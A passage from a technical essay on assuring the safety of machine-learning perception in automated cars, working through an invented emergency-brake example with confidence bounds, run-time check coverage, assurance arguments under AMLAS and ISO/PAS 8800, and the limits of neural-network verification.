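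The search yields a list of weaknesses rather than a failure rate, and a search that finds nothing may have covered the wrong inputs. A search method designed for a particular purpose may also not be the best one for it. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) compared ways of choosing test inputs for neural networks and found that some methods did worse at their intended purpose than methods designed for a different one.

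Researchers have checked the link to failures most directly for searches. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) looked for the image changes that would most alter the output of a rover's steering network. A large change in output is only a proxy for failure, because the rover may correct itself a moment later. The researchers therefore replayed every image change twice in a simulator and recorded whether the rover left its permitted area. A car developer can similarly run each difficult scene through the tracker, the radar check and the planner, and count odd detections separately from actual brakings.

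### Looking inside the network

Some measures examine the network's internal calculations. A heat map marks the parts of an image that most influenced an answer. If the map for a false lorry lights up on the gantry's shadow, the team knows what to photograph next. Neuron coverage borrows an idea from software testing:

neuron coverage = neurons that at least one test input activates / all neurons

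A line of ordinary code that no test has run may contain an undiscovered bug, but the analogy with neurons is weak because the same neurons take part in right and wrong answers. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, object that artificial images can raise neuron coverage without resembling the unfamiliar inputs a network will meet in reality. *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) adds that such metrics assess one component in isolation and do not measure how components interact. The brake in the invented example fails through such an interaction, when the radar confirms the camera's mistake.

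Burton acknowledges that introspective measures may not capture anything that leads to errors, and gives them a supporting role. That role seems right. A heat map can explain a failure the team has already found, but a high coverage figure shouldn't count towards a validation target unless the developer has shown that raising it exposes more real failures.

### Do good scores predict good driving?

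The best recent evidence on this comes from simulation and concerns planners, not detectors. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for planners that were tested in both open loop and closed loop. An open-loop test compares a planned path with a recording, and the plan has no effect on what happens next. In a closed-loop test, the simulated car follows its plan and other traffic reacts.

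| Open-loop measure | Planners | Rank correlation with closed-loop driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the human driver's path | 7 | −0.36 |
| Avoiding collisions | 8 | 0.45 |
| Progress along the route | 8 | 0.83 |
| Combined score | 8 | 0.90 |

A smaller distance is better, so the first value should be strongly negative if the measure worked. Ranking the seven planners in their own table gives an even weaker value, about −0.14. With only eight planners, a rough 95% interval for the collision measure runs from about −0.4 to 0.9, so that measure could be anything from useless to very good.

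Progress did so well partly because the driving score penalises slow cars as well as crashes. SafeDrive, the planner with the best collision score, came fifth of eight in closed-loop driving because it was too cautious. A validation target for safety needs to be compared with collisions alone.

*iPad* (2025) tested 20 training checkpoints for each of two versions of one planner and found that better open-loop collision scores went with worse closed-loop driving. The paper's explanation is that other cars in the recording can't react, so the open-loop test counts some collisions that real drivers would have avoided. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives another reason for such mismatches, which also applies to detectors. Recorded driving is almost entirely uneventful, so a score averaged over it mostly reflects situations in which nothing could go wrong.

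Researchers seldom measure the gap between simulation and real driving in terms of safety. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a review, counted 107 studies that used sensor or perception measures, such as detection accuracy or image similarity. Only three used safety distances or near misses. A developer with several past versions of a detector in service could test each proposed metric by comparing how the versions rank on it with how they rank on false brakings per hour. Few developers have enough versions, or enough false brakings, to get a clear answer.

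### Run-time checks

Burton's third category covers checks that run while the car is driving. He measures their diagnostic coverage separately for each class of error, which matters because an overall figure can hide poor coverage of one class. Suppose 95% of a camera's false objects vanish within two frames and 5% persist, and only the persistent ones make the car brake. A check that catches 99% of the brief ones and 20% of the persistent ones catches 95% overall, but it misses 80% of those that make the car brake.

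Coverage figures tend to be based on few errors. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) tested a monitor in 100 difficult scenarios. In 31 of them, a perception network fell below its safety requirement without any internal sign of trouble. The monitor caught 29 of these 31 failures (93.5%) and raised no false alarms in normal driving. If the failures are independent, the lower bound on coverage at γ = 95% is about 81%. This bound applies to failures like those in the chosen scenarios.

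Detectors of unfamiliar inputs are meant to recognise images unlike the training data. The simplest rejects an image if the network's highest class probability is too low. Henriksson and colleagues tested this and two more elaborate methods on four image classifiers, using pictures from other datasets as the unfamiliar inputs. On the hardest set, a threshold that rejected 95% of the unfamiliar pictures also rejected between 46% and 72% of the ordinary ones, which is too many for a car to discard. Some kinds of object appeared in both sets, which made the task harder. With one classifier, all three methods rated images of random noise as more familiar than real photographs.

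Plausibility checks compare an output with what is physically possible. If a detected pedestrian jumps ten metres between two frames, the detection is probably wrong. These checks work well against errors that appear and disappear between frames, but poorly against a false detection of a stationary lorry on the road ahead, because a real lorry could be stopped there. Redundant sensors are the strongest of the usual checks because they provide new information.

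### When the check fails with the model

A network and the checks on it rarely fail independently. A check that uses the network's confidence depends on the network that made the error, and two networks trained on the same images may both have been trained without examples of wheelchairs. Heavy spray can blind a camera and a lidar at once.

Henriksson and colleagues found that, on the hardest set, detectors of unfamiliar inputs improved almost in line with the classifier's accuracy, so the least accurate classifier, which most needed a check, had the worst detectors. Between classifiers whose accuracy differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point, the detectors' ability to separate familiar from unfamiliar images differed by up to 10 points, and by up to 20 on another set. Developers who retrain a network therefore also need to measure its detectors again.

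The radar in the invented brake shows how this works in numbers. Suppose gantries cause 8% of the camera's persistent false objects. The radar vetoes only 10% of these, because steel reflects radar, and 97% of all others:

0.08 × 10% + 0.92 × 97% ≈ 90%

The claim of 90% coverage holds on average, but coverage falls to 71% in a region where gantries cause 30% of the false objects. There, the car brakes falsely about once every 1,700 hours instead of every 5,000, even if the camera produces no more false objects than before.

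Coverage can also fall when the car gets better. If the developer retrains the camera and halves the false objects that have nothing to do with gantries, the radar's coverage drops from 90% to 84%, because fewer of the easy cases remain. The camera now produces 46% fewer persistent false objects, but false braking falls by only about 14%. A developer who combined the new camera rate with the old coverage would wrongly claim a 46% reduction in false braking.

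### The cost of showing the radar's coverage

The camera's limit of 2 × 10⁻³ persistent false objects per hour depends on the radar's 90%, and that figure needs its own test. By the formula for a run without failures, showing at γ = 95% that the radar vetoes at least 90% of false objects takes

ln(0.05) / ln(0.9) ≈ 28.4, so 29

independent false objects, all of which the radar vetoes. A camera exactly at its limit produces one every 500 hours, so collecting 29 takes about 14,500 hours on average. Testing the whole car for false braking would have taken 14,980. The decomposition reduced the camera's test to 1,500 hours and moved nearly all of the remaining effort to the radar.

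Claiming more or less for the radar doesn't help.

| Claimed veto share | Camera limit per hour | False objects needed, all vetoed | Hours to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 | 12,500 |
| 90% | 2 × 10⁻³ | 29 | 14,500 |
| 99% | 2 × 10⁻² | 299 | 14,950 |

A stronger claim about the radar's veto allows the camera to produce more false objects, but supporting that claim requires observing proportionally more of them. The effort approaches that of the original test because a false object that the radar fails to veto is a false braking.

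These figures are low. For 95% confidence in the camera and radar results together, each needs 97.5%, which raises the radar test to 36 false objects, or 18,000 hours. Even a radar that vetoes 99% of false objects has only a 75% chance of vetoing all 29. The test also takes longer with a good camera. One that produces false objects at a tenth of the permitted rate would need about 145,000 hours to produce 29.

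So the developer has to collect false objects faster than they occur in ordinary driving. Betschinske and colleagues suggest replaying synchronised camera and radar recordings from earlier cars, which works if the new camera makes the same kinds of mistake in the same places. Several other approaches need no old recordings.

The team could count briefer false objects. If those lasting at least three frames occur once every ten hours, collecting 29 would take 290 hours. This approach assumes that the radar vetoes brief and persistent false objects equally often, which is doubtful, because a brief one usually isn't caused by anything solid, while one that lasts a second often is. The team can at least check whether the veto rate declines with duration. If it does, the brief ones overstate how often the radar vetoes persistent ones.

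Injecting false objects is faster still. Software inserts an imaginary lorry into the camera's output at random moments, and the team records whether the radar rejects it. Twenty-nine trials take an afternoon. But the road is usually empty at a random moment, so the radar detects nothing that could confirm the lorry. The method assumes that camera mistakes are unrelated to what the radar detects, so it leaves out the common cause that the team most needs to examine.

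Subset simulation splits a rare event into steps, which *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes as turning one difficult estimate into a series of easier ones. For the camera, a simulator could estimate how often a false object lasts three frames, how often one that lasts three goes on to last six, and how often one that lasts six goes on to last ten, restarting each time from the cases that got that far. The simulator then produces the radar's response to the scenes where the object lasts ten frames. It must reproduce how the camera and radar react to the same piece of steel, and matching each sensor separately is not enough.

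Driving where false objects are likely still uses the real sensors and real roads. The team seeks out gantries, low sun and wet tunnels, measures the veto rate for each cause, and weights the results by how often each cause occurs in operation. It needs to pass 29 different gantries rather than the same one 29 times. It also needs to know how often each cause occurs, and to have some reason to believe that its list includes every important cause.

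The team can avoid measuring the radar at gantries by assuming that it vetoes nothing there. If gantries account for 8% of false objects, the radar then has to veto 97.8% of the rest to reach 90% overall, and the team needs 137 false objects to show this instead of 29. Most developers would do better to reduce the gantry errors by design, with more gantries in the training set or a map of where they stand, and then measure the errors that remain.

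A large fleet makes much of this unnecessary. If 1,000 customers' cars run the brake's software for an hour a day without letting it act, in about two weeks they collect 14,500 hours and also the 14,980 hours for the direct test of false braking, which doesn't need the 90%. The developer has to keep the software unchanged for those weeks, find out afterwards whether each reported object was real, and choose cars that don't all pass the same gantries.

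## Combining the evidence into one assurance argument

The developer of the hypothetical emergency brake now has one result for the camera and another for the radar, from different recordings. Neither result alone shows that the car brakes falsely no more than once in 5,000 hours, so the developer has to explain to an assessor why the two together show it.

### Burton's combined formula

Burton joins all the evidence in one expression, given here in simpler symbols:

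[E_k(S_k, N) ≥ VT_k and DC_k ≥ D_k, for every k] ⇒ind 1 − λ ≥ AC

N is the trained network without its run-time checks, and each k is a safety-relevant property of N, such as its rate of false objects. For each k, the evidence function E_k, evaluated for N on the sample set S_k, must meet the validation target VT_k. The run-time checks must also catch enough of the errors related to k, so the measured diagnostic coverage DC_k must be at least the required value D_k. If both conditions hold for every k, the developer infers that the failure rate λ of the whole component, including the checks, is low enough to meet the component acceptance criterion AC.

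In the invented brake example, each hour of driving is one input. The camera's target is 1 − 0.002 = 0.998, the radar's required coverage is 0.90, and AC is 1 − 0.0002 = 0.9998.

The "ind" marks the arrow as inductive, which means that true premises don't guarantee a true conclusion. A network can meet every target on its samples and still fail too often on the road. Burton calls this inference a "leap of faith" and wants the developer to choose evidence that makes the leap as small as possible.

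Besides the correlation with remaining failures described earlier, the developer has to argue that each property corresponds to a weakness that could cause a dangerous failure and that the method measures the property accurately. The list of properties must also be complete. If the list omits glare, the formula has no term for it, and the detector can fail at sunset even when every term holds.

The arrow can represent links of very different strength. If the camera produces at most 0.002 false objects per hour in operation and the radar vetoes 90% of them, multiplication gives a false braking rate of at most 0.0002 per hour, though the two measured values may not hold on the road. No such calculation exists for a robustness score, so the developer has to argue both that the score holds on the road and that it implies a limit on failures there.

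Burton uses the same sample set to measure a property and the coverage of its errors. This rarely works for a good network, which makes too few errors to measure coverage. In 1,500 hours without a persistent false object, the radar has none to veto, so its coverage is undefined (zero divided by zero). The developer therefore needs one sample for the property and another for the coverage.

Some errors have no run-time check. Burton's analysis of a pedestrian detector lists none for wrong classifications, so D_k is zero for these errors and the network has to meet the full requirement by itself. Plausibility checks can catch many false pedestrians, so a developer may accept more false pedestrians to get fewer missed ones. Every such trade changes several terms of the formula, and the developer has to measure them again. Burton expects that for many applications the argument will be convincing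 only if the developer also restricts where or how often the function is available.

### How the chances of error add up

The argument from the brake's camera to serious injuries uses five numbers: the rate of persistent false objects, the radar's coverage, and the three probabilities that lead from a false braking to an injury. If the developer calculates a bound for each number at γ = 95%, each bound has at most a 5% chance of being wrong. By the union bound, the chance that at least one is wrong is no more than the sum, 25%, however the errors are related, so all five are correct at least 75% of the time. This is only slightly pessimistic here, since independent errors would give 77%.

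For 95% overall confidence, the developer can allow each of the five bounds a 1% chance of error, which means γ = 99% for each. A test without failures then takes 54% longer than at γ = 95%. The developer can also divide the 5% unequally. If one test is much more expensive than the other four, it can be given 4% and the others 0.25% each. The expensive test is then 30% shorter than with equal shares, and the others are 30% longer.

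As with the 20 operating conditions earlier, 95% confidence for each test is enough if the developer fixes all the targets in advance and releases the car only if every test passes. The developer needs the stricter levels when calculating with the measured bounds, for example to offset a weak radar result against a strong camera result.

The false-braking rate depends on only two of the five numbers. With γ = 97.5% for each, the camera needs about 1,840 hours without a persistent false object, and the radar needs the 36 vetoes calculated earlier.

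### The parts of an assurance argument

An assurance argument starts with a broad claim, which its author divides into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering — Systems and software assurance — Part 2* lists context, claims, inferences and evidence among the parts of such an argument. Context is the set of conditions under which a claim applies, such as the ODD and the software version.

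Many engineers draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which the Safety-Critical Systems Club defines in its *GSN Community Standard* (2021). A claim appears as a "goal" and a piece of evidence as a "solution". A "strategy" between a goal and its subgoals explains how the goal breaks down. Assumptions and justifications have their own symbols, as do goals that still lack support.

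Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote argument templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl, use a related notation with only five kinds of step: splitting a claim into parts, replacing it with a claim about something equivalent, making it more precise, calculating or proving a value, and attaching evidence. Each step needs a side claim that explains why it is valid. For example, if the calculation multiplies the camera's rate by the share of false objects that the radar lets through, the side claim is that the radar's 90% applies to this camera's false objects. Authors often leave side claims out of an outline, but Bloomfield and colleagues require them in a real case.

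An assurance argument can also include counter-arguments, or "defeaters". A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as three false brakings in the first 2,000 hours of customer driving. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for the claim, such as learning that all 1,840 test hours came from twelve routes. The brake may still be safe in that case, but the evidence no longer shows it. To find defeaters, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest building a counter-case to refute the claim.

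Quantifying these doubts is harder. Bloomfield and colleagues describe the "calculus of confidence" as a research topic and expect that assessors will often judge qualitatively whether a doubt is still significant. A developer who is unsure about the routes could address the doubt by driving more of them, but shouldn't just lower 95% to 93%, because nothing supports the size of that reduction.

Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026) consider the argument from the assessor's side in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* ("homologation" means official approval). They want assessors to judge the risk without retesting the whole system, partly by examining claims, reasoning and evidence in isolation. This can expose a weak test but miss a fault in how the parts combine. For example, the camera and radar reports may each be sound but describe different software versions.

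Locherer and colleagues also recommend using indicators to check the argument's claims after release. For a person detector, an indicator could raise an alarm after five missed detections in a row. The brake's developer could count how often the radar confirms an object that turns out not to exist. An alarm leads to an analysis of the cause and, if necessary, an update.

### The finished argument for the emergency brake

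The table sets out the finished argument. All its values are invented, and its results are arithmetic.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Main claim | Within its ODD, the car brakes falsely at most once in 5,000 hours (γ = 95%) |
| Context | One frozen software version; a false object counts if it lasts at least ten frames |
| Strategy | Multiply the camera's rate of false objects by the share that the radar lets through |
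| Camera evidence | No persistent false object in 1,840 representative hours, so at most 2 × 10⁻³ per hour (γ = 97.5%) |
| Radar evidence | 36 different false objects, all vetoed, so coverage of at least 90% (γ = 97.5%) |
| Assumption | The 36 false objects resemble those that this camera will produce on the road |
| Counter-argument | The radar confirms false lorries at steel gantries |
| Answer | The brake has a map of gantries and ignores stationary objects there |

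The assumption is the weakest part, because the developer took the 36 false objects from recordings of earlier cars.

This answer to the counter-argument means the developer has to reopen the separate argument about missed obstacles, because a brake that does not respond to stationary objects at gantries may also fail to respond to a lorry stopped under one. The developer also has to run both tests with the map active and explain what happens when a road authority builds a new gantry.

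The argument so far covers only false braking. To reach the acceptance criterion of 10⁻⁸ serious injuries per hour, the developer also needs bounds on the three probabilities from field data. Suppose the estimate that 1% of collisions cause serious injury comes from 100 such injuries in 10,000 recorded collisions. Its upper bound at γ = 99% is then about a quarter higher. If the developer uses that bound, the tolerable rate of false braking falls from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, and the camera test takes about a quarter longer.

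### What AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800 prescribe

The best-known procedure for building such an argument for a trained network is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York. Paterson and colleagues describe six stages, each of which ends with the developer filling in a ready-made GSN pattern.

| Stage | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Describes the component's role and surroundings, and lists its safety requirements without reference to machine learning |
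| 2. Requirements | Translates them into measurable requirements on performance and robustness, and checks these by expert review or simulation |
| 3. Data | Sets requirements for relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness, then creates separate development, internal test and verification data |
| 4. Learning | Trains candidate models, logs the reasons for each design decision and selects one model |
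| 5. Verification | Tests the model on data independent of its development and, where possible, proves some properties formally |
| 6. Deployment | Records the assumptions about hardware and surroundings, tests the integrated component and plans monitoring |

The stages make it hard to leave out part of the argument, but none of them sets a sample size or a confidence level. The verification pattern includes goals to show that the requirement holds on the test data and that those data are sufficient. Burton's leap of faith is the step from those goals to the claim that the requirement holds on the road, and the developer has to justify that step in writing. Paterson and colleagues' open questions include how to define precise metrics for safety requirements and how to justify data requirements.

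ISO/PAS 8800 also combines numbers with reasoning. The 2024 draft has subclauses on "The role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments", on categories of evidence and on evaluating the argument. An annex adds "assurance claim points", places where the developer can attach further support to an assumption, an inference or a piece of evidence.

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), published by the British standards body BSI, sets out several of the requirements in PD ISO/PAS 8800. Each test case must have pass/fail criteria, and the developer must justify the refined safety requirements and argue that the chosen measures are effective. A detector can therefore pass all its tests and still lack an acceptable argument if the developer can't explain why the pass criteria are strict enough.

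### A stop-sign detector

Hawkins, who also worked on AMLAS, applies ISO/PAS 8800 to the same traffic-sign detector as Paterson and colleagues. His use case starts from a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles and derives three safety requirements:

- **SR1:** The detector finds stop signs on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
- **SR2:** It reports a stop sign where there is none in less than 1% of frames.
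- **SR3:** It places stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

SR2 follows the wording of Paterson and colleagues. Hawkins instead forbids false detections "with a probability > 99% per frame", which could be read as allowing them in 99% of frames. He also doesn't give the permissible number of missed signs, so nobody can check whether 95% is strict enough. A detector would meet SR1 even if it missed one sign in 20 in every frame where that sign appeared, as long as it found all the others. A car with this detector that passed 40 stop signs in 1,000 miles would run two of them.

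Hawkins replaces the three requirements with a single requirement that mean average precision be at least 0.90 in all the weather, lighting and sign conditions listed earlier. The dataset has about 52,000 images from German roads, covering 43 classes of sign, with 20% of each class set aside for internal testing. The data must meet five requirements.

| Data requirement | Hawkins's check | What remains open |
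|---|---|---|
| Images represent those from the car's camera | The other camera has comparable performance and the same resolution | The mounting position, which his own footnote includes |
| All signs exist on UK roads | Staff remove images of other signs | Signs that exist only in Britain are still missing |
| Each box contains the whole sign | Trained labellers and random checks | The rate of labelling errors |
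| Equal numbers of every sign in the UK regulations | Staff merge rare wildlife signs and drop surplus speed-limit signs | How well the detector tells the merged signs apart |
| Every viable combination of conditions | Synthetic images fill the gaps | Whether each class has every combination |

The last requirement is demanding. One image of each of the 1,728 combinations counted earlier, for each of the 43 classes, would take up to 74,304 images, which is more than the whole German set contains.

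### Does a score of 0.90 meet the safety requirements?

A mean average precision of 0.90 does not guarantee that a detector meets any of the three requirements. A detector that finds 90% of stop signs, never finds the other 10% and makes no false detections scores 0.90, but it misses twice as many signs as SR1 allows.

A detector can also get a high score despite too many false detections. Suppose a test set has 1,000 images with one stop sign each. The detector finds 970 of the signs and reports 50 false ones in 50 different images, with confidence scores distributed like those of the correct detections. Its score is about 0.92, but it reports a false sign in 5% of frames, five times the limit in SR2. The score depends on the number of false detections relative to real signs, whereas the SR2 limit is relative to frames, and most frames on the road contain no stop sign.

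SR3 requires a position in metres, but the score uses the overlap between the predicted and true boxes in the image. If the car estimates distance from the size of the box, a box with 90% overlap can place a sign that is 80 metres away at 84 metres. Keeping the error within 1.2 metres at that distance would require an overlap of about 97%. Hawkins's text doesn't specify a minimum overlap.

Hawkins recognises that the 0.90 needs validation and proposes to show that an overlap that violates the score's limit also violates SR3. This is the wrong way round, because it would prove that a detector accurate enough for SR3 reaches the score. The developer has to prove that a detector that reaches the score is accurate enough for SR3. Paterson and colleagues word the check the same way.

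The text gives neither confidence bounds for its results nor the size of the verification set. If the 52,000 images were spread evenly over the classes, the internal test set would contain about 240 images of stop signs. The detector could miss at most 6 of them, a measured detection rate of 97.5%, and still show a detection rate of 95% at γ = 95%. Even this limit assumes that every image shows a different sign. Hawkins does keep the verification data separate from the images used to choose between candidate models.

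### Haze, camera and country

Hawkins reports that the selected model keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5, as measured with DeepCert, a tool that adds a controlled amount of haze to images and combines tests with formal proofs. Paterson and colleagues call their version of this plot illustrative and say it supports the robustness requirement only if 0.5 exceeds the haze expected in normal operation. Hawkins doesn't convert 0.5 into a visibility in metres, so the developer can't compare it with fog on the road or write it into the ODD. He also wants the detector to cope with fog as well as a competent human driver, but gives no human result to compare it with. The proofs are narrower in scope than the score because they show only that the network won't misclassify particular images. Paterson and colleagues would use another method to verify that it doesn't miss signs.

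The change of camera and country could easily matter. If the detector finds 97.5% of signs in the German images, a loss of 2.5 percentage points in Britain would use up its margin over SR1.

A direct test in Britain would need little data. The developer could drop the combined score and test the three requirements separately, each at a confidence level of about γ = 98.3%, to get 95% confidence jointly. SR3 sets no success rate, so this calculation assumes 95% for it too. The team would then need one random frame from each of 80 different British stop signs, with every sign found and correctly placed, and 408 separate scenes with no stop sign and no false detection. A detector that finds 98% of signs would pass the stop-sign part only about 20% of the time, so it would be sensible to use more signs and allow a few misses. Each difficult condition, such as fog, would need its own sample.

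Hawkins describes the use case as a single iteration and expects a real project to repeat the stages many times. The use case is a good guide to which documents the developer has to produce, but its argument that the detector is safe fails where the 0.90 figure replaces the safety requirements.

### An earlier public safety case

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* applied AMLAS from start to finish in 2022 to an emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs only in a simulator. The system's developers published the software, the data and all 34 documents that AMLAS then prescribed. They set separate limits for missed pedestrians, false detections, runs of misses and position errors, so a good result on one can't offset a bad result on another.

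To make a complete case possible, the makers limited the ODD to a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The simulator offered eight human figures, three of which they reserved for verification. The verification data show these figures in 1,848 scenarios, but cover only three human appearances. Another 40 scenarios contain non-human objects, all cubes or pyramids, and the makers concluded that simulated data particularly limit the validity of such negative examples. The case therefore supports a claim about the system in simulation, and the makers warn against using it in a real vehicle.

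### A reviewer's checklist

| Fault | Sign of it |
|---|---|
| The target has no link to the acceptance criterion | The argument contains "95%" or "0.90" but no tolerable number of failures per hour or mile |
| One score replaces several requirements | A reviewer can invent a detector that reaches the score and breaks a requirement |
| An implication runs the wrong way | The text shows that safe detectors reach the target, not that detectors which reach the target are safe |
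| The result has no allowance for chance | A percentage appears without a sample size or confidence level |
| Frames count as independent | The report gives thousands of images but not the number of drives, places or objects |
| The chances of error don't add up | Every bound is at 95%, and so is a result calculated from all of them |
| A run-time check counts twice | The team measured the error rate with the check active, then multiplied by the share of errors that the check misses |
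| The evidence describes different products | Software versions, cameras or settings differ between test reports |
| The coverage applies to other errors | The team tested the check on brief or injected errors, but the claim concerns persistent ones |
| The samples don't match the ODD | The test report names another country, season or mounting position |
| The test set has become training data | The score rises with each release on the old set but not on a new one |
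| Nobody looked for counter-arguments | The argument lists no doubts, or only doubts that the development team raised and closed itself |

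## What separates the argument from a proof

A safety argument can avoid every fault on that checklist and still reach a false conclusion. The camera and radar may both pass well-designed tests, yet the finished car may still brake falsely once every 1,000 hours. A proof would rule this out, but nobody can write one for a camera detector, and a lack of computing power is only part of the reason.

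### What a proof would need

The statement to prove is the safety contract: for every possible input that satisfies the assumptions, the component's output meets the guarantees. A proof needs

- an exact definition of the assumptions, which settles for every possible image whether it satisfies them,
- an exact definition of the guarantees, including the correct answer for every image,
- an exact description of the component as it runs in the car, including the chip's arithmetic and the checks after the network,
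- and a chain of valid steps that covers every image satisfying the assumptions.

The description and the chain of steps are difficult but ordinary problems of computer science. The definitions are a different kind of problem. A camera image consists of about 6.2 million numbers, and nobody can write a formula over those numbers that is true exactly when the image shows a pedestrian. A developer who had such a formula could install it in the car instead of a neural network.

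Defining the contract over scenes is much easier than defining it over images, since "a person is standing 40 metres ahead" is a clear statement about the world. But the proof then needs a model of how light, lens and sensor turn every such scene into an image, and someone has to show that the model is right.

The relaxed contract, which requires only a high probability of meeting the guarantees, also depends on the operating distribution. In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd (2023) use the term "assurance gap" for the unknown difference between the failure rate a developer estimates and the actual rate in operation. They expect developers to close this gap with both statistics and qualitative argument.

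### Where the argument relies on inference

The finished argument for the invented emergency brake crosses this gap in four places.

| Inference | In the invented brake | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| From the sample to operation | The camera produced no persistent false object in 1,840 test hours, so it will produce few for customers | Customers use roads that the test routes left out |
| From the metric to failures | The radar vetoed 36 recorded false objects, so it will veto at least 90% of this camera's | The new camera makes mistakes that the radar confirms |
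| From the specification to safety | The car brakes falsely at most once in 5,000 hours, so it causes at most 10⁻⁸ serious injuries per hour | Other cars follow more closely in the places where the brake errs |
| From today to later years | The roads and the camera will stay much as they were during the test | Road authorities put up new gantries, and the lens gets scratched |

The confidence level covers only part of the first inference: chance variation in test hours drawn from the right distribution. Errors in the other inferences multiply. If customers' roads produce 1.5 times as many false objects as the test roads, the radar lets through 1.5 times the assumed share of them, and another car is close behind 1.5 times as often as assumed, the rate of serious injuries is 3.4 times what the developer calculated. If changes on the roads add another factor of 1.5, the rate is about five times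 the calculated one, even though no single assumption is off by more than a factor of 1.5.

Developers can sometimes remove an inference by changing the task. Burton and Herd give the example of a pedestrian detector whose developers have an incomplete idea of what counts as a pedestrian. One remedy in the paper is to require the detector to find all obstacles. The specification then no longer depends on a definition that might leave out someone in a wheelchair. However, the vehicle would probably brake more often for harmless objects, such as plastic bags.

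### A condition that the sample misses

Suppose a detector misses every pedestrian in a wheelchair and nobody else, and that wheelchair users make up 1 in 10,000 of the pedestrians it meets. The team tests it on 10,000 independently drawn pedestrians. The probability that none of them uses a wheelchair is

(1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 37%

In that case the detector gets a perfect score. Robustness and calibration results from the same images can look excellent too, because none of those images shows a wheelchair. A coverage check would help only if its list of conditions included wheelchairs.

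The zero-failure bound is still correct. At γ = 95%, 10,000 pedestrians without a miss give an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the failure probability, and the true value is 1 in 10,000. But the bound applies to the average over all pedestrians. After n units without a failure, a group that makes up less than about 3/n of the operating inputs can have a failure rate of 100% without contradicting the bound. Wheelchair users could be such a group, so the bound alone doesn't show that the component detects them.

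A larger sample makes the team more likely to see the problem. With about 29,960 pedestrians, the chance of including at least one wheelchair user is 95%. Even then, the team could dismiss a miss as a permitted failure, because one miss in 29,960 gives a bound of about 1.6 in 10,000, and a detector with a limit of 2 in 10,000 would pass. The team therefore has to investigate every failure, even when the detector passes the test.

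How much an investigation helps depends on how many other failure conditions remain undiscovered. Suppose a second detector fails in 100 different rare conditions, each of which makes up one in a million inputs, so its failure rate is also 1 in 10,000. A test on 30,000 pedestrians reveals about three failures, almost certainly from three different conditions. If the team fixes all three, 97 remain and the failure rate falls by only 3%. With the first detector, understanding a single failure would have been enough to remove the whole problem, yet the same test result gives both detectors the same statistical bound.

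A method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing roughly estimates how much a sample has missed. The team sorts its inputs into kinds, counts the kinds that occur exactly once and divides by the size of the sample. If 12 kinds occur once among 10,000 pedestrians, about 0.12% of future pedestrians will be of kinds that the sample doesn't contain. This is the share of unfamiliar inputs, not of failures, since the detector may handle many unfamiliar people well. The estimate also depends on how the team sorts its inputs. If it distinguishes only adults from children, it will find no kind that occurs once and will wrongly conclude that it has seen everything.

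### What verification tools can prove

Proofs about neural networks exist. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes 25 sets of problems for tools that search for such proofs. The table shows how network size and the breadth of the claim vary across the sets.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Claim to prove |
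|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | A property of the turn advice over a range of aircraft states |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | The answer stays the same if every value in one image changes by up to 1/255 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | The answer stays the same under small changes to one image |
| Vehicle images from a generator | 0.5–68 million | 5 | The distance recognised in the image matches the distance requested |
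| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | The answer stays the same when one, several or all pixels of an image change slightly |

The aircraft networks come closest to a proof over an operating range. Their five inputs describe the state of the aircraft, so engineers can state a requirement over a range of each input and use a tool to check that it holds throughout. A camera has no such short list of meaningful inputs. Even though each aircraft network has only 300 neurons, some of the original proofs took days.

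The competition includes networks of realistic size, such as the image classifier with 138 million parameters. But the claims become narrower as the networks grow, and for the largest they cover only slight changes to single images. More complex designs also have to be kept small. The vision transformers have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of small test images correctly, which is far too low for a car.

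Claims about slight changes cover very little of what a camera records. Suppose a tool has proved that a detector's answer stays the same as long as no value in a frame changes by more than a set limit. The camera then takes a second picture of the same motionless scene, and sensor noise keeps each of the 6.2 million values within the limit with a probability of 99.9%, independently of the others. The probability that the whole second picture lies within the proved region is

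0.999^6,220,800 ≈ 10⁻²⁷⁰³

If the noise has a normal distribution, the limit has to be roughly six times its standard deviation to include about 99% of repeat pictures. Once the car moves forward, the whole picture changes and the proof no longer applies. A proof around each of a million test images would have the same weakness.

The traffic-sign networks show what such proofs don't cover. The largest network classified 96.5% of German test images correctly, but only 88.2% of Belgian ones and 81.5% of Chinese ones, even though its makers had removed all classes that don't exist in Germany. Even if every certificate around the German images were valid, the certificates would not reveal this drop.

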